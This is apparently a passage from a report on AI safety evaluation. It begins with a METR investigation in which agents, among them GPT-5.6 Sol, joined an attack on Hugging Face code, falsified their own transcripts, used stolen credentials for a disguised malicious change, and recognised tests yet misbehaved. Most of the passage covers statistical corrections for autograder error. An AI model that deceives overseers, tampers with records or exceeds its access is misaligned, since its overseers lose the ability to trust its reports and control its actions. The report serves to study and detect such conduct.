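The investigators ran twelve searches over the full set, each for one kind of behavior. GPT-5.6 Sol listed the relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the top-rated passages and a random selection of the rest. An early search for deception missed cases where agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. The investigators came across examples during follow-up work and added a search for them, which led to at least 96 cases. This is an example of returning to unflagged runs, and it depended on someone noticing a kind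 of misconduct that the first rubric didn't describe.

The analysis agents also made mistakes that a careful person probably wouldn't have made. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code under a harmless-looking description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that the proposal was malicious and deceptive. METR also could not rule out that the analysis agents had deliberately misled it, because GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that took part in the attack.

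Human checking reduced these problems but could not remove them. People read many messages and some randomly chosen parts of transcripts, but analysis agents had picked out most of the transcript passages they read. Those agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to read or use much of the results from several of the twelve searches. When a classifier could not reliably separate two kinds of tampering, the investigators merged the categories rather than publish a misleading breakdown, and other evaluators could easily do the same.

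METR is less confident in these findings than in those from simpler incidents that people can investigate by hand, but it says the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. Both points seem right. The claim that hundreds of agents joined the attack would hold even with a fair number of labelling errors, but a judgement about why one agent joined may depend on a few lines that only GPT-5.6 Sol read in full.

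### When the agent recognizes the test

All of these methods are for finding misconduct that appears in the transcript. A capable model may behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Its transcript could then be identical to that of a model that always behaves well, so reviewers could not distinguish the two by reading, however carefully.

Some evidence supports this concern. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was often aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Test environments can also contain clues that they are tests. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, error messages showed file paths containing the word "benchmark". Dubois and colleagues note that researchers discovered this only later. A model that refused a harmful task in AgentHarm may have been responding to the file path.

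Reviewers can still find a clue that the task is a test, even if they can't tell how it affected the model's behavior. The evaluator can then remove the clue and run the tasks again. If the model does more harm this time, the first score was too favorable. If nothing changes, that is only mildly reassuring, because the model may have recognized the test in some other way.

Models often write down their suspicion that they are being tested. Inspect Scout can search transcripts for signs of evaluation awareness, and OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning. During the Hugging Face incident, agents wrote at length about how they thought their work would be scored, and attacked anyway. So reviewers can sometimes see test awareness, and it does not always produce good behavior. But because this evidence comes from agents that wrote their thoughts down, we can't infer from it how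 many others recognized a test without writing so. METR considers it a good sign that OpenAI avoids training models against their written reasoning, since such training could teach them to hide their intentions.

METR also finds some reassurance in GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior. The model cheated and concealed misbehavior fairly openly, and OpenAI shared incidents it had found by monitoring the model's use inside the company. METR infers that OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a later model seemed to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Fewer detected incidents could mean either less misconduct or worse detection. The reassurance is limited, though, because monitoring that catches an agent cheating openly might not catch a careful one.

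Testing reviewers and monitors on known cases can help separate the two explanations. Business Standard reports that an October 2026 OpenAI publication on detecting misalignment described testing the company's monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents. If the monitors still catch these incidents at the same rate, and the new model also misbehaves less in ordinary use, the improvement is more likely to be real. If the model misbehaves less only in tests, it has probably learned to recognize the tests. This comparison requires the company's internal records, which an outside evaluator with access only to the model doesn't have.

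## Correcting an autograder's score with a sample of human labels

A labelled sample of responses from the model under test shows how often the autograder errs and lets the evaluator correct its score. In the batch of 2,000 responses, the autograder flags 15% as harmful when the true rate is 10%. Suppose people label a random sample of 200, which happens to have the same proportions as the batch. It then has 20 harmful responses, of which the autograder flagged 18, and 180 safe ones, of which it flagged 12. Several correction methods combine these counts with the autograder's 2,000 grades to give a better estimate. They differ in precision and in how badly they fail when the labelled responses come from another model.

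### Three corrections on the batch

The simplest correction multiplies the flagged rate by the autograder's precision. People find 18 of the 30 flagged responses harmful, so the corrected rate is 15% × 0.6 = 9%. The Coin Flip study adjusted its attack success rates this way. People only have to read the flagged responses, but the method leaves out harmful responses that the autograder missed. Its result is always the true rate times the autograder's sensitivity, here 10% × 0.9. If the autograder caught only half of the harmful responses, the corrected rate would be 5%, and reading the flagged responses wouldn't reveal the error.

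Reviewers can correct the estimate by also reading some unflagged responses. In the sample, 2 of the 170 unflagged responses (1.2%) are harmful. Unflagged responses make up 85% of the batch, so they add 85% × 1.2%, or about 1 percentage point, bringing the estimate to 10%.

The Rogan-Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening, starts from sensitivity and specificity instead. The first section gave the rate that an autograder with known error rates would report. Solving that relation for the true rate gives

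true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the batch, this is (0.15 + 0.933 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.933 − 1) = 0.083 / 0.833 = 10%. The numerator subtracts the 6.7% that the autograder would flag if every response were safe. If the autograder flags less than that, which can easily happen by chance with a very safe model, the formula gives a negative rate. Lee and colleagues, who recommend this correction for autograders, cut their intervals off at zero.

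Prediction-powered inference, a more recent method, corrects the score without using sensitivity or specificity. The evaluator calculates the autograder's average error in the human sample and subtracts it from the autograder's score for the whole batch. Each of the 12 false alarms counts as +1 and each of the 2 misses as −1, so the average error is (12 − 2) / 200, or 5 percentage points, and the corrected score is 15% − 5% = 10%.

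Prediction-powered inference also works unchanged for scores on a scale, since the evaluator can subtract the average difference between automated and human scores. For these scores, Rogan-Gladen needs a table of how often the autograder gives each score to items with each true score, which has 36 entries for six categories. The Rogan-Gladen correction can still help. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues with 200 labels, the autograder put about 312 of 1,000 items in a category that actually held 250, and the correction reduced this count to about 265.

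### How much uncertainty remains

A real sample of 200 won't match the batch exactly. Suppose that by chance it contains 34 flagged responses and 22 harmful ones, so its human rate is 11%. The evaluator can tell that the sample is unusual, because the autograder flagged 17% of it but only 15% of the batch. The corrections differ in how far they adjust for this:

corrected rate = human rate in the sample + weight × (flagged rate in the batch − flagged rate in the sample)

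A weight of 0 ignores the autograder and leaves the estimate at 11%. Plain prediction-powered inference uses a weight of 1 and gives 11% − 2% = 9%, which adjusts too far. The most precise estimate uses a weight equal to the covariance of the human and automated grades divided by the variance of the automated grades. In the batch, 10% of responses are harmful, 15% are flagged, and 9% are both, so the covariance is 0.09 − 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.075. The variance is 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275, so the weight is 0.075 / 0.1275 ≈ 0.59. The corrected rate is then 11% − 0.59 × 2% ≈ 9.8%.

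Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this weight is how much more likely a flagged response is to be harmful than an unflagged one, here 60% minus 1.2%. The sample has four more flagged responses than the batch's 15% flag rate predicts, so it should contain about 2.4 extra harmful ones. The weighted correction subtracts these, which lowers the estimated harmful rate by 1.2 points. With yes/no grades, this correction gives the same answer as the repaired precision-only method.

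Fiedler shows that the Rogan-Gladen estimator fits the same formula, with a weight of 1 / (sensitivity + specificity − 1). That weight is 1.2 in the batch, so the estimator adjusts the score even more than the plain correction does.

| Method | Weight | Standard error | 95% interval around 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 2.1 points | 5.8% to 14.2% |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | 0.59 | 1.6 points | 6.9% to 13.1% |
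| Plain prediction-powered inference | 1 | 1.9 points | 6.3% to 13.7% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.2 | 2.2 points | 5.8% to 14.2% |

These figures treat the 2,000 prompts as a sample from a larger set the evaluator could have used. The standard errors would be slightly smaller for an evaluator who cares only about this batch. The figures are also based on all 2,000 automated grades. Lee and colleagues' formula keeps the labelled and unlabelled responses separate, which raises Rogan-Gladen's standard error to 2.4 points.

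The best correction narrows the interval by only a quarter, and it still contains the developer's ceiling of 12%. The reason is that the autograder's grades explain only about half of the variation in the human verdicts. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, give a formula for the standard error that makes this visible:

standard error = human-only standard error × √(1 − *r*² × unlabelled share)

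Here *r* is the correlation between the human and automated grades. In the batch, *r*² is 0.49 and 90% of responses are unlabelled, so the standard error is 2.12 × √(1 − 0.44) ≈ 1.6 points, about the same as with 360 human labels and no autograder. Grading a million more responses automatically would only reduce it to 1.5 points.

The autograder's 93% agreement with people helps so little because most of it is on clearly safe responses. A flagged response has a 60% chance of being harmful, so the human verdict on it is still almost as uncertain as a coin toss. Flagged responses make up only 15% of the batch but account for about four-fifths of the variation in human verdicts that the autograder doesn't explain.

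Rogan-Gladen does no better here than using the human labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which their method beats human labels alone, and this batch narrowly fails to meet them. All seven autograders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, also failed to meet them, although GPT-4.1-mini met them on an easier benchmark. Chen and colleagues prove that with large samples, Rogan-Gladen is less precise than plain prediction-powered inference unless the autograder is perfect.

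A random sample also gives an imprecise estimate of sensitivity. Only 20 of the 200 labelled responses are harmful. If the autograder flagged 18 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. The specificity estimate uses the other 180 responses, so its plausible range is narrower, from 89% to 96%.

Even so, uncertainty about specificity affects the corrected rate more. With the other figures fixed, the Rogan-Gladen estimate ranges from 9% to 13% across the range for sensitivity, but from 5% to 13% across the range for specificity. Safe responses outnumber harmful ones nine to one, so a one-point error in specificity moves the estimate nine times as far as the same error in sensitivity. Shen and colleagues make the same point about rare failures in general. Uncertainty about sensitivity matters more when the evaluator wants to say how much harm the autograder misses, or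 when an attack makes harmful responses common.

### Whether the intervals contain the true rate

A 95% interval should contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The share of samples in which it actually does is called its coverage, and researchers can measure it in simulations, where they know the true rate.

Lee and colleagues simulated an autograder with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, using 1,000 test cases and 200 labels. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of 21 true rates, the Rogan-Gladen interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. At most of these rates, an interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, because more test cases make the interval narrower without moving it closer to the true rate.

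The method had 100 labels of each kind in that simulation. People would have to label about 1,000 randomly sampled responses from the batch to find 100 harmful ones. The Chatbot Arena test was more realistic because it measured the autograder's errors on a random 10% of the human votes. Coverage was between 95% and 99% for six models, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

Chen and colleagues compared all the methods in batches of 2,000 cases, with about 20, 100 or 200 human labels and an autograder whose sensitivity and specificity ranged from 60% to 80%. Every correction's 90% intervals had close to 90% coverage, though Rogan-Gladen's coverage was often higher when labels were few because its intervals were too wide. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, the weighted intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the plain ones. When both were 60%, Rogan-Gladen's intervals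 were about ten times as wide as the weighted ones.

They then tested on real human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as autograders. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, and in each of 1,000 trials they used a random 10% of them as labels.

| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Raw autograder score | From 0% to nearly 100% | Not given |
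| Weighted prediction-powered inference | Close to 90% | 27 to 30 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | Slightly above 90% | 35 to 44 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 points |

A Rogan-Gladen interval 90 points wide is almost certain to contain the true value, but it is too wide to be useful. The weighted correction also did poorly in this test. With 41 to 49 votes split about evenly, the ordinary formula for human labels alone gives intervals 24 to 26 points wide. The autograders were so poor at predicting votes that adding their grades seems to have made the estimate slightly worse. In theory, the weight falls towards zero for a useless autograder, which protects the evaluator, but the evaluator can't estimate the weight well with so few labels.

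In all of these tests, the labelled cases were drawn at random. Arawjo examined what happens when they are not, using nine significance tests corrected by prediction-powered inference. A significance test wrongly finds a difference about as often as the matching confidence interval misses the true value, so its error rate also indicates how reliable the interval is. Across 2,046 simulated scenarios per test in which no difference existed, false-positive rates stayed near the intended level. The tests did worse when the labelled cases were not selected at random, although those comparing two models on the same items tolerated mild departures from random selection. In a safety evaluation, such departures can occur unintentionally, for example if reviewers skip the most disturbing responses.

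Arawjo also warns against the bootstrap, a popular way to make intervals by repeatedly resampling the data. With fewer than 100 cases, most bootstrap intervals were too narrow.

Shen and colleagues accept a small bias in exchange for less random error. They first use the human sample to set limits on the autograder's sensitivity and false alarm rate, then find the harmful rate that best fits all the grades within those limits. If the autograder flagged 18 of 20 harmful responses, their default limits for sensitivity would be about 78% and 94%. On SafeRLHF, a dataset of safe and unsafe answers, their method reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. Applying it separately to responses grouped by the autograder's confidence reduced the error by more than 30% when labels were scarce.

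These gains are smaller than they sound, because a 30% cut in squared error reduces the typical error by only about 16%. The default limits are 75% intervals, so in roughly 44% of samples at least one of the two true rates would fall outside its interval. The main results also don't include coverage, which is how often an interval contains the true value. A developer deciding whether a model is below a ceiling needs to know this and can't infer it from a lower average error.

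### Labels from another model or attack

Reusing labels from an earlier model or attack would save a lot of human work, and each correction allows this under a different assumption. Suppose the evaluator labels the batch and uses the results to correct a new model's score. In the first case below, the new model is much safer, with a true rate of 1%, and the autograder's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. In the second, the true rate is still 10%, but the new model explains its refusals at length, and specificity falls to 86.3%, the figure in Lin and colleagues' sample.

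| Method | What must stay the same | Safer model (true rate 1%) | Longer refusals (true rate 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw autograder score | Nothing, since it uses no labels | 7.5% | 21.3% |
| Precision only | Harmful share of flagged responses | 4.5% | 12.8% |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference | Harmful shares of flagged and of unflagged responses | 5.6% | 13.7% |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | Autograder's average error | 2.5% | 16.3% |
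| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 1.0% | 17.6% |

Rogan-Gladen gives exactly the right rate for the safer model but is the worst of the four corrections for the model with longer refusals. The weighted correction is the most precise when the labels come from the same model, but it overstates the safer model's rate more than fivefold. It still treats 60% of flagged responses as harmful, although only 12% of the safer model's flagged responses are.

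A new attack can cause a different error. Suppose it makes half of the responses harmful, and many of the harmful ones open with a refusal and then help anyway, so the autograder's sensitivity drops from 90% to 70%. The autograder would flag 38.3% of responses. Rogan-Gladen with the old error rates would correct this to 38%, which is 12 percentage points too low.

Lee and colleagues claim that their method "remains unbiased under distribution shift", unlike the alternatives. They tested this in a simulation where the true rate was 50% in the test data and between 25% and 75% in the labelled data. They held sensitivity and specificity fixed, so the simulation could only confirm that Rogan-Gladen handles cases like the safer model in the table. They argue that fixed error rates are realistic because evaluators use the same autograder and prompt for both datasets, but the same autograder can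 make more mistakes on one kind of response than on another. They concede in their appendix that length, style or the type of prompt could break the assumption.

Fiedler tested it on exam questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, with answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B graded the answers. Youden's J, a common summary of an autograder's quality, is sensitivity + specificity − 1. It is 0 for a grader that guesses, 1 for a perfect one and 0.83 for the batch's autograder. On biology questions, Mistral Large's J was 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Gemma 4's J was 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's. For both graders, the difference between the two models' answers was too large to be chance.

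Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen in biology. The Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates estimated that Gemma was 33 points behind with one autograder and 22 points behind with the other, and neither interval came close to the true difference. Measuring error rates separately for each model avoided this overconfidence but produced intervals about 100 points wide. Weighted prediction-powered inference, with labels for each model, correctly ranked Gemma higher but overestimated its lead at 13 to 15 points, and three of its four intervals missed the true value.

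Checking whether J differs between the models doesn't guarantee that using shared error rates is safe either. On mathematics questions, the differences in J could have been due to chance, and the two models were almost equally accurate. The Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 and 5.7 points, with intervals that excluded zero.

Chen and colleagues also found unstable error rates. GPT-4o-mini's specificity was 74% when it compared Claude Opus 4 with one model and 44% with another. This evidence is weaker because each figure comes from about 25 human votes.

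None of this evidence comes from grading harmful responses, and the biology autograders were unusually bad. Rogan-Gladen divides by J, which magnifies an error in the assumed rates about tenfold when J is 0.09 but only 1.2-fold in the batch. A good safety autograder would not reverse a comparison by so much. Still, the web-agent autograder in the previous section overstated one model's successes much more than another's, and the safety autograder that flagged refusals with explanations would give worse scores to models that explain their refusals.

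The robustness claim therefore holds when a model changes how often it does harm, but not when it changes how it writes. A new model or attack will often change both. Lee and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: measure error rates separately for different kinds of response, such as short and long ones, and correct each group. This would work for the second case in the table if the autograder's specificity had fallen only because the new model wrote more long refusals. Checking this requires people to label some of the new model's responses, which, as Fiedler notes, reduces the saving from reuse. Once the evaluator has a reasonably large random sample from the new model, weighted prediction-powered inference is more precise and doesn't assume that error rates stay the same.

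### Estimating grader bias and model differences together

AISI takes another approach, in which a single regression estimates how the autograder differs from people and how the models differ from each other. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, explain it through an imaginary researcher who scores 100 answers from 1 to 10 and has an autograder score them too. The regression places each answer on a hidden continuous scale:

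hidden score = overall average + *b* × grader

The grader variable is +1 for the autograder and −1 for the person, so the gap between them is 2*b*. The regression also estimates the cutpoints that divide the hidden scale into the ten scores, so the step from 3 to 4 can differ in size from the step from 8 to 9. Because the regression is Bayesian, it gives a range of plausible values for each quantity. In the example, the whole 95% range for the gap is below zero, so the autograder is harsher than the researcher.

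In the next version of the example, the 100 answers come from two models that each answered the same 50 questions, and the researcher wants to know which model is better. She adds a second term to the regression for the model that wrote the answer. The result again shows that the autograder is harsher, and it also shows that model A scores higher than model B after accounting for that harshness. She can therefore validate the autograder and compare the models in the same study. All the data are simulated, so the example demonstrates the method but gives no evidence about real autograders.

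The same idea works for yes/no safety labels, with log odds as the hidden scale. The odds of a harmful label in the batch are 0.10 / 0.90 for people and 0.15 / 0.85 for the autograder, a gap of 0.46 in log odds. Dubois and colleagues mention a common convention that differences within ±0.18 are too small to matter. That margin could be too wide for a safety evaluation, because a shift of 0.18 raises a rate of 10% to 11.7%, just under the developer's ceiling.

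False alarms and misses also cancel out in a single gap, so an autograder with 100 of each would have no gap. Assuming a constant gap also differs from assuming constant sensitivity and specificity. For a model with a true rate of 1%, a gap of 0.46 implies that the autograder would report 1.6%, whereas the batch's error rates imply 7.5%.

Adding an interaction term to the regression lets the gap differ from model to model instead of assuming it is constant. Dubois and colleagues propose this term for testing whether autograders favor their own output, but it would also detect an autograder that is harsher on one model's long refusals. Estimating the term requires human labels for both models. If people have labelled only model A, the regression can't distinguish between model B doing more harm and the autograder grading model B more harshly.

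## Choosing how many responses people review, and which

With 200 randomly chosen labels, even the best correction left it unclear whether the model is under the developer's ceiling of 12%. The evaluator can get a more precise estimate by paying for more reviews or choosing more carefully which responses people read. How much either helps depends mainly on how well the autograder's grades predict human verdicts.

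### Kim's formula for the number of reviews

Kim treats grading as a two-stage design. The autograder grades all *N* responses, then people review *n* of them, drawn at random with probabilities that the evaluator sets. Planning starts from *n\**, the number of human labels that would give the desired precision without an autograder. *R*² is the share of the variation in human verdicts that the autograder's grades explain. If every response has the same chance of review, Kim's formula can be written as

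*n* = *n\** × (1 − *R*²) / (1 − *R*² × *n\**/*N*)

In Kim's example, *n\** is 200, *R*² is 0.7 and the autograder grades 2,000 items. The numerator is 60 and the denominator is 0.93, so 65 reviews combined with the autograder's grades give as precise an estimate as 200 reviews would alone.

As *N* grows, the denominator approaches 1 and the number of reviews falls towards a floor of *n\**(1 − *R*²), here 60. The benefit of a larger *N* depends on *R*². For a target of 100 labels, doubling the autograded items from 200 to 400 cuts the reviews from 33 to 25 if *R*² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if it is 0.1.

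In the batch of 2,000 responses, *R*² is 0.49. Suppose the developer wants a 95% interval that extends two percentage points either side of 10%, which puts its upper end at the ceiling. With human labels alone, this would take about 864 reviews, or 43 hours of reading. With the autograder, the formula gives 559 reviews, or 28 hours. Adding prompts can reduce the number of reviews further, but not below 441.

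The evaluator has to take *R*² from a pilot study, and a pilot that overestimates it leads to too few reviews. If the pilot gave 0.7 but the true value was 0.49, those 65 reviews would be worth only about 124 human labels, not 200. Kim suggests deliberately planning with a low value. A wrong *R*² reduces precision but doesn't bias the estimate, because the evaluator still knows each response's chance of review. The formula assumes human verdicts are correct, and Kim works through it on paper without testing it on real ratings.

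### How little a weak autograder can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when people label a random sample and all grades are yes/no, no unbiased method can make each human label worth more than 1 / (1 − *R*²) labels used alone. This limit on the savings is another form of Kim's floor. The paper also proves that *R*² is at most 0.5 if the autograder agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task. Such an autograder can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

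They had in mind a new model that outperforms the model grading it. In a safety evaluation, "succeeding" means giving a safe response, so the condition holds whenever the autograder's error rate is at least as high as the model's rate of harmful responses. That depends little on which model is more capable.

The batch does not quite meet the condition, because the autograder agrees with people on 93% of responses and 90% are safe. Even so, each human label combined with the autograder is worth at most 1.96 human labels used alone. For a model with a harmful rate of 1%, an autograder with the same sensitivity and specificity would have an *R*² of about 0.10, and each label would be worth 1.1. The autograder therefore saves the least human labeling on the safest models, unless its error rate falls along with their harmful rate.

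An autograder can agree with people on most responses without reducing the number they need to label. If 1% of responses were harmful and an autograder flagged a random 1%, it would agree with people on 98% of responses but save no labels.

Dorner and colleagues then calculated how much an autograder could at best reduce the number of human labels needed on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. The autograder less than doubled the effective number of human labels, except when the strongest models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the autograder's probabilities instead of its yes/no verdicts helped a little, and brought the gain for one more model slightly above a doubling. A 2026 autograder could do better on the same tasks, because the proof allows larger gains when the autograder makes far fewer mistakes than the model it grades.

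Their limit also assumes that every response has the same chance of review. An evaluator who reviews some kinds of response more often than others can do somewhat better.

### Five ways to spend 500 reviews

Suppose the evaluator can pay for 500 reviews of responses from the batch, which take 25 hours of reading, and the true rate is 10%. The standard errors in the table are for the rate in this batch.

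| What people review | Harmful responses found, on average | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 300 flagged responses only | 180 | 9% | None, but always one point too low |
| A random 500, human labels alone | 50 | 10% | 1.2 points |
| A random 500, with weighted prediction-powered inference | 50 | 10% | 0.8 points |
| All 300 flagged and a random 200 of the other 1,700 | 182 | 10% | 0.6 points |
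| A random 220 flagged and 280 unflagged | 135 | 10% | 0.6 points |

If people review only flagged responses, they run out after 300 and leave 200 of their 500 reviews unused. Using those 200 on a random sample of the unflagged responses removes the bias. The resulting estimate is about as precise as one from 1,100 randomly chosen human labels, or 2.2 labels for each review. If the evaluator also accounts for chance in which 2,000 prompts are in the batch, the standard error is 0.9 points, compared with 1.3 for reviewing a random 500 responses without the autograder.

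The split of 220 and 280 is the most precise, by a small margin. It comes from a standard survey rule that makes the number of reviews in each group proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its human verdicts. Most evaluators would probably prefer to review all 300 flagged responses, since that finds another 47 harmful ones for the developer to study.

These estimates are unbiased only because the evaluator knows each response's chance of review. Every flagged response is reviewed, so each has a weight of 1. An unflagged response has a 200 in 1,700 chance of review, so each one reviewed has a weight of 8.5. On average, the random 200 contain 2.35 harmful responses, which represent 20 after weighting, and the total is 180 + 20 = 200. An evaluator who forgot the weights and divided the 182 harmful responses found by the 500 reviewed would report a harmful rate of 36%.

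Weighting cannot correct for responses that had no chance of review, which is why flagged-only review stays at 9%. It also fails if reviewers pick whatever looks interesting, because nobody knows how likely each response was to be picked. The evaluator should therefore draw the sample by computer, save each response's probability of selection, and record any response that a reviewer skips.

The estimate of the misses rests on very few responses. Each harmful response among the random 200 moves the estimated overall rate by 0.43 points, and there is an 8% chance of finding none. The estimated overall rate would then be 9%, and the usual formula would give a standard error of zero. The exact Clopper-Pearson interval avoids this false certainty. With no harmful responses in 200, it allows for up to 1.8% of the unflagged responses being harmful, so the overall rate could be as high as 10.6%.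 *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) uses this interval as its conventional baseline because the usual formula breaks down for rates near 0% or 100%.

### Review rates by dimension or by true label

Kim also considers reviewing different dimensions at different rates, since an autograder may grade one quality well and another poorly. Suppose there are 500 items on each of two dimensions, with an *R*² of 0.8 on the first and 0.3 on the second, and the target is the precision of 200 human labels. The design with the fewest reviews takes 33 on the first dimension and 61 on the second, 94 in all. Kim compares this with a design that needs 195, but that design puts most of its reviews on the dimension the autograder already grades well. By Kim's formula, reviewing both dimensions at the same rate would take 101.

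The largest saving over equal rates in Kim's calculations is 12.9%, when *R*² is 0.8 on one dimension and 0.1 on the other. When the values are 0.6 and 0.3, the saving is barely 2%. An evaluator can reasonably use equal rates when *R*² differs only moderately between dimensions.

Dividing the batch by the autograder's verdict saves much more. It reaches the standard error of 0.6 points with 500 reviews, 35% fewer than the roughly 764 that a random sample with the weighted correction would need. Kim's calculation assumes that human verdicts vary equally within each group. In the batch, they vary much more among the flagged responses than among the unflagged ones, so the evaluator usually learns very little from reviewing an unflagged response.

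When an autograder gives scores rather than yes/no verdicts, the evaluator can sort responses into more than two groups. Hofer and colleagues found that estimates based on these groups help most when there are a few hundred human labels and the autograder's scores aren't linearly related to the human scores. Grouping can improve the estimate even if people have already reviewed a simple random sample.

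Lee and colleagues propose dividing the human-labelled cases by their true label instead. A small pilot, for example ten cases of each label, gives rough error rates, which determine how many more of each to collect. For the batch, the best ratio under their variance formula is about 7.5 safe responses for each harmful one. A random sample already has nine to one, so switching to their method would gain almost nothing. Collecting equal numbers, as is common for validation sets, would widen the part of the interval that comes from the human labels by about a quarter. A response's true label is unknown until a person has read it, so this method mainly suits evaluators who can draw on a large set of existing labels.

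### What each selection rule misses

Sending people only the flagged responses catches false alarms and gives the evaluator confirmed examples of harm, but it can't find a miss.

Sending people the cases where the autograder's confidence is low catches borderline responses but misses confident mistakes, and an autograder's confidence is often a poor guide to its errors. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, measured how well GPT-4-turbo's confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones on AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot comparisons. When the model stated its confidence as a number, the AUROC was 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. When confidence was taken from the probability the model assigned to its verdict, the AUROC was 0.64. GPT-4-turbo is an old model and the task was judging preferences, so the evaluator needs to measure how well confidence predicts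 errors for the autograder in use.

In theory, people can find most of an autograder's errors by reviewing the responses on which it disagrees with a second autograder. If the second had the same sensitivity and specificity as the first but made independent errors, the two would disagree on 260 responses in the batch, including 18 of the first one's 20 misses and 112 of its 120 false alarms. But the Coin Flip study found that autograders tend to share errors, and people who review only disagreements never see a response that both graders got wrong. If the second autograder caught only 17% of the first one's misses, the disagreements would include three of the 20.

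An evaluator can also choose responses by stakes, for example by having people read every response to a prompt about weapons. If the batch had 100 of these, reading them would take five hours and catch every error among them, including those an autograder made with high confidence and those all autograders share. The selection depends on the prompt rather than the grade, so a poor autograder can't keep a response on the chosen topics from being reviewed. This method provides no information about the other 1,900 responses, and someone has to decide in advance which topics are dangerous.

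Random review doesn't systematically exclude any kind of response, but it is bad at finding rare ones. A random sample of 500 would include only about five of the batch's 20 misses. If two of the 2,000 responses showed a new kind of harm, reviewers would have a 56% chance of seeing neither.

Evaluators can combine these rules. They might review all the weapons responses, all the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest, and weight each response according to its chance of review. Only the random sample shows how much the other rules missed.

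### Sampling in proportion to expected error

Instead of forming groups, Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, give every item its own chance of review, based on how uncertain a model is about it. For a harmful rate, the estimate is the average over all responses of

autograder's grade + (human label − autograder's grade) / chance of review

where the second part applies only to responses that people reviewed. The estimate is unbiased even if the autograder is poor, provided that every chance is known and above zero. If all the chances are equal, the method reduces to plain prediction-powered inference.

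Giving a response a very small chance of review can badly distort the estimate. Suppose the autograder rates a harmful response as almost certainly safe, so the response has a 1-in-1,000 chance of review. If it is drawn, it counts as 1,000 harmful responses, or half the batch. Zrnic and Candès reduce this risk by picking some responses uniformly at random. If half of the 500 reviews are picked this way, every response has at least a 12.5% chance of review, and none can count as more than eight.

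They also derive the best possible rule, which sets the chance of review in proportion to the square root of the expected squared error. For yes/no grades, this is the square root of the probability that the autograder is wrong. In the batch, a flagged response is 34 times as likely to be wrong as an unflagged one, so it should have about six times the chance of review.

Leaving out the square root removes the whole benefit. If each response's chance of review were proportional to its probability of error, 100 reviews would cover about 86 flagged responses and 14 unflagged ones, and the standard error would be 2.6 points, the same as for choosing all 100 at random. The square-root rule divides the reviews about evenly between flagged and unflagged responses and lowers the standard error to 1.8 points. For yes/no outcomes, Zrnic and Candès use the uncertainty without a square root, but they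 also choose some responses at random, which compensates. If half of the 100 reviews are chosen at random, the division is again about even and the standard error is 1.8 points.

They tested the method on an opinion poll, census data and protein structures. The poll was the closest to a safety evaluation. In it, a model predicted from people's backgrounds whether they approved of a politician's messages. For Joe Biden's messages, the method needed over 85% fewer human answers than random sampling without predictions, but only about 25% fewer than random sampling with them. If random sampling without predictions needed 1,000 answers, the predictions would save about 800 and choosing whom to ask would save about 50 more. Choosing which data to collect helped more with the census data, where the method needed over 60% fewer answers than random sampling with predictions.

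Selecting by uncertainty can also be worse than selecting at random. This happened when Zrnic and Candès trained the poll model on only ten answers, until they retrained it on new answers along the way. Later papers confirm that the method depends on good uncertainty estimates. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor ones can lead to noisy estimates and wide intervals. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, call the original framework brittle when uncertainty estimates are noisy, and propose learning a smoother rule from the data. Wu (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, tested a version that repeatedly picks the next item from all those still unlabelled. Across eight datasets, it beat the earlier one-by-one method in most settings, but comparisons with uniform sampling and other simple methods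 showed that the extra adaptivity sometimes made results worse.

For a typical safety evaluation, reviewing the flagged responses and a random sample of the rest is probably enough. This provides most of the benefit of reviewing the whole batch, and it doesn't depend on the autograder being able to identify its own errors.

### Guaranteed agreement on the cases an autograder keeps

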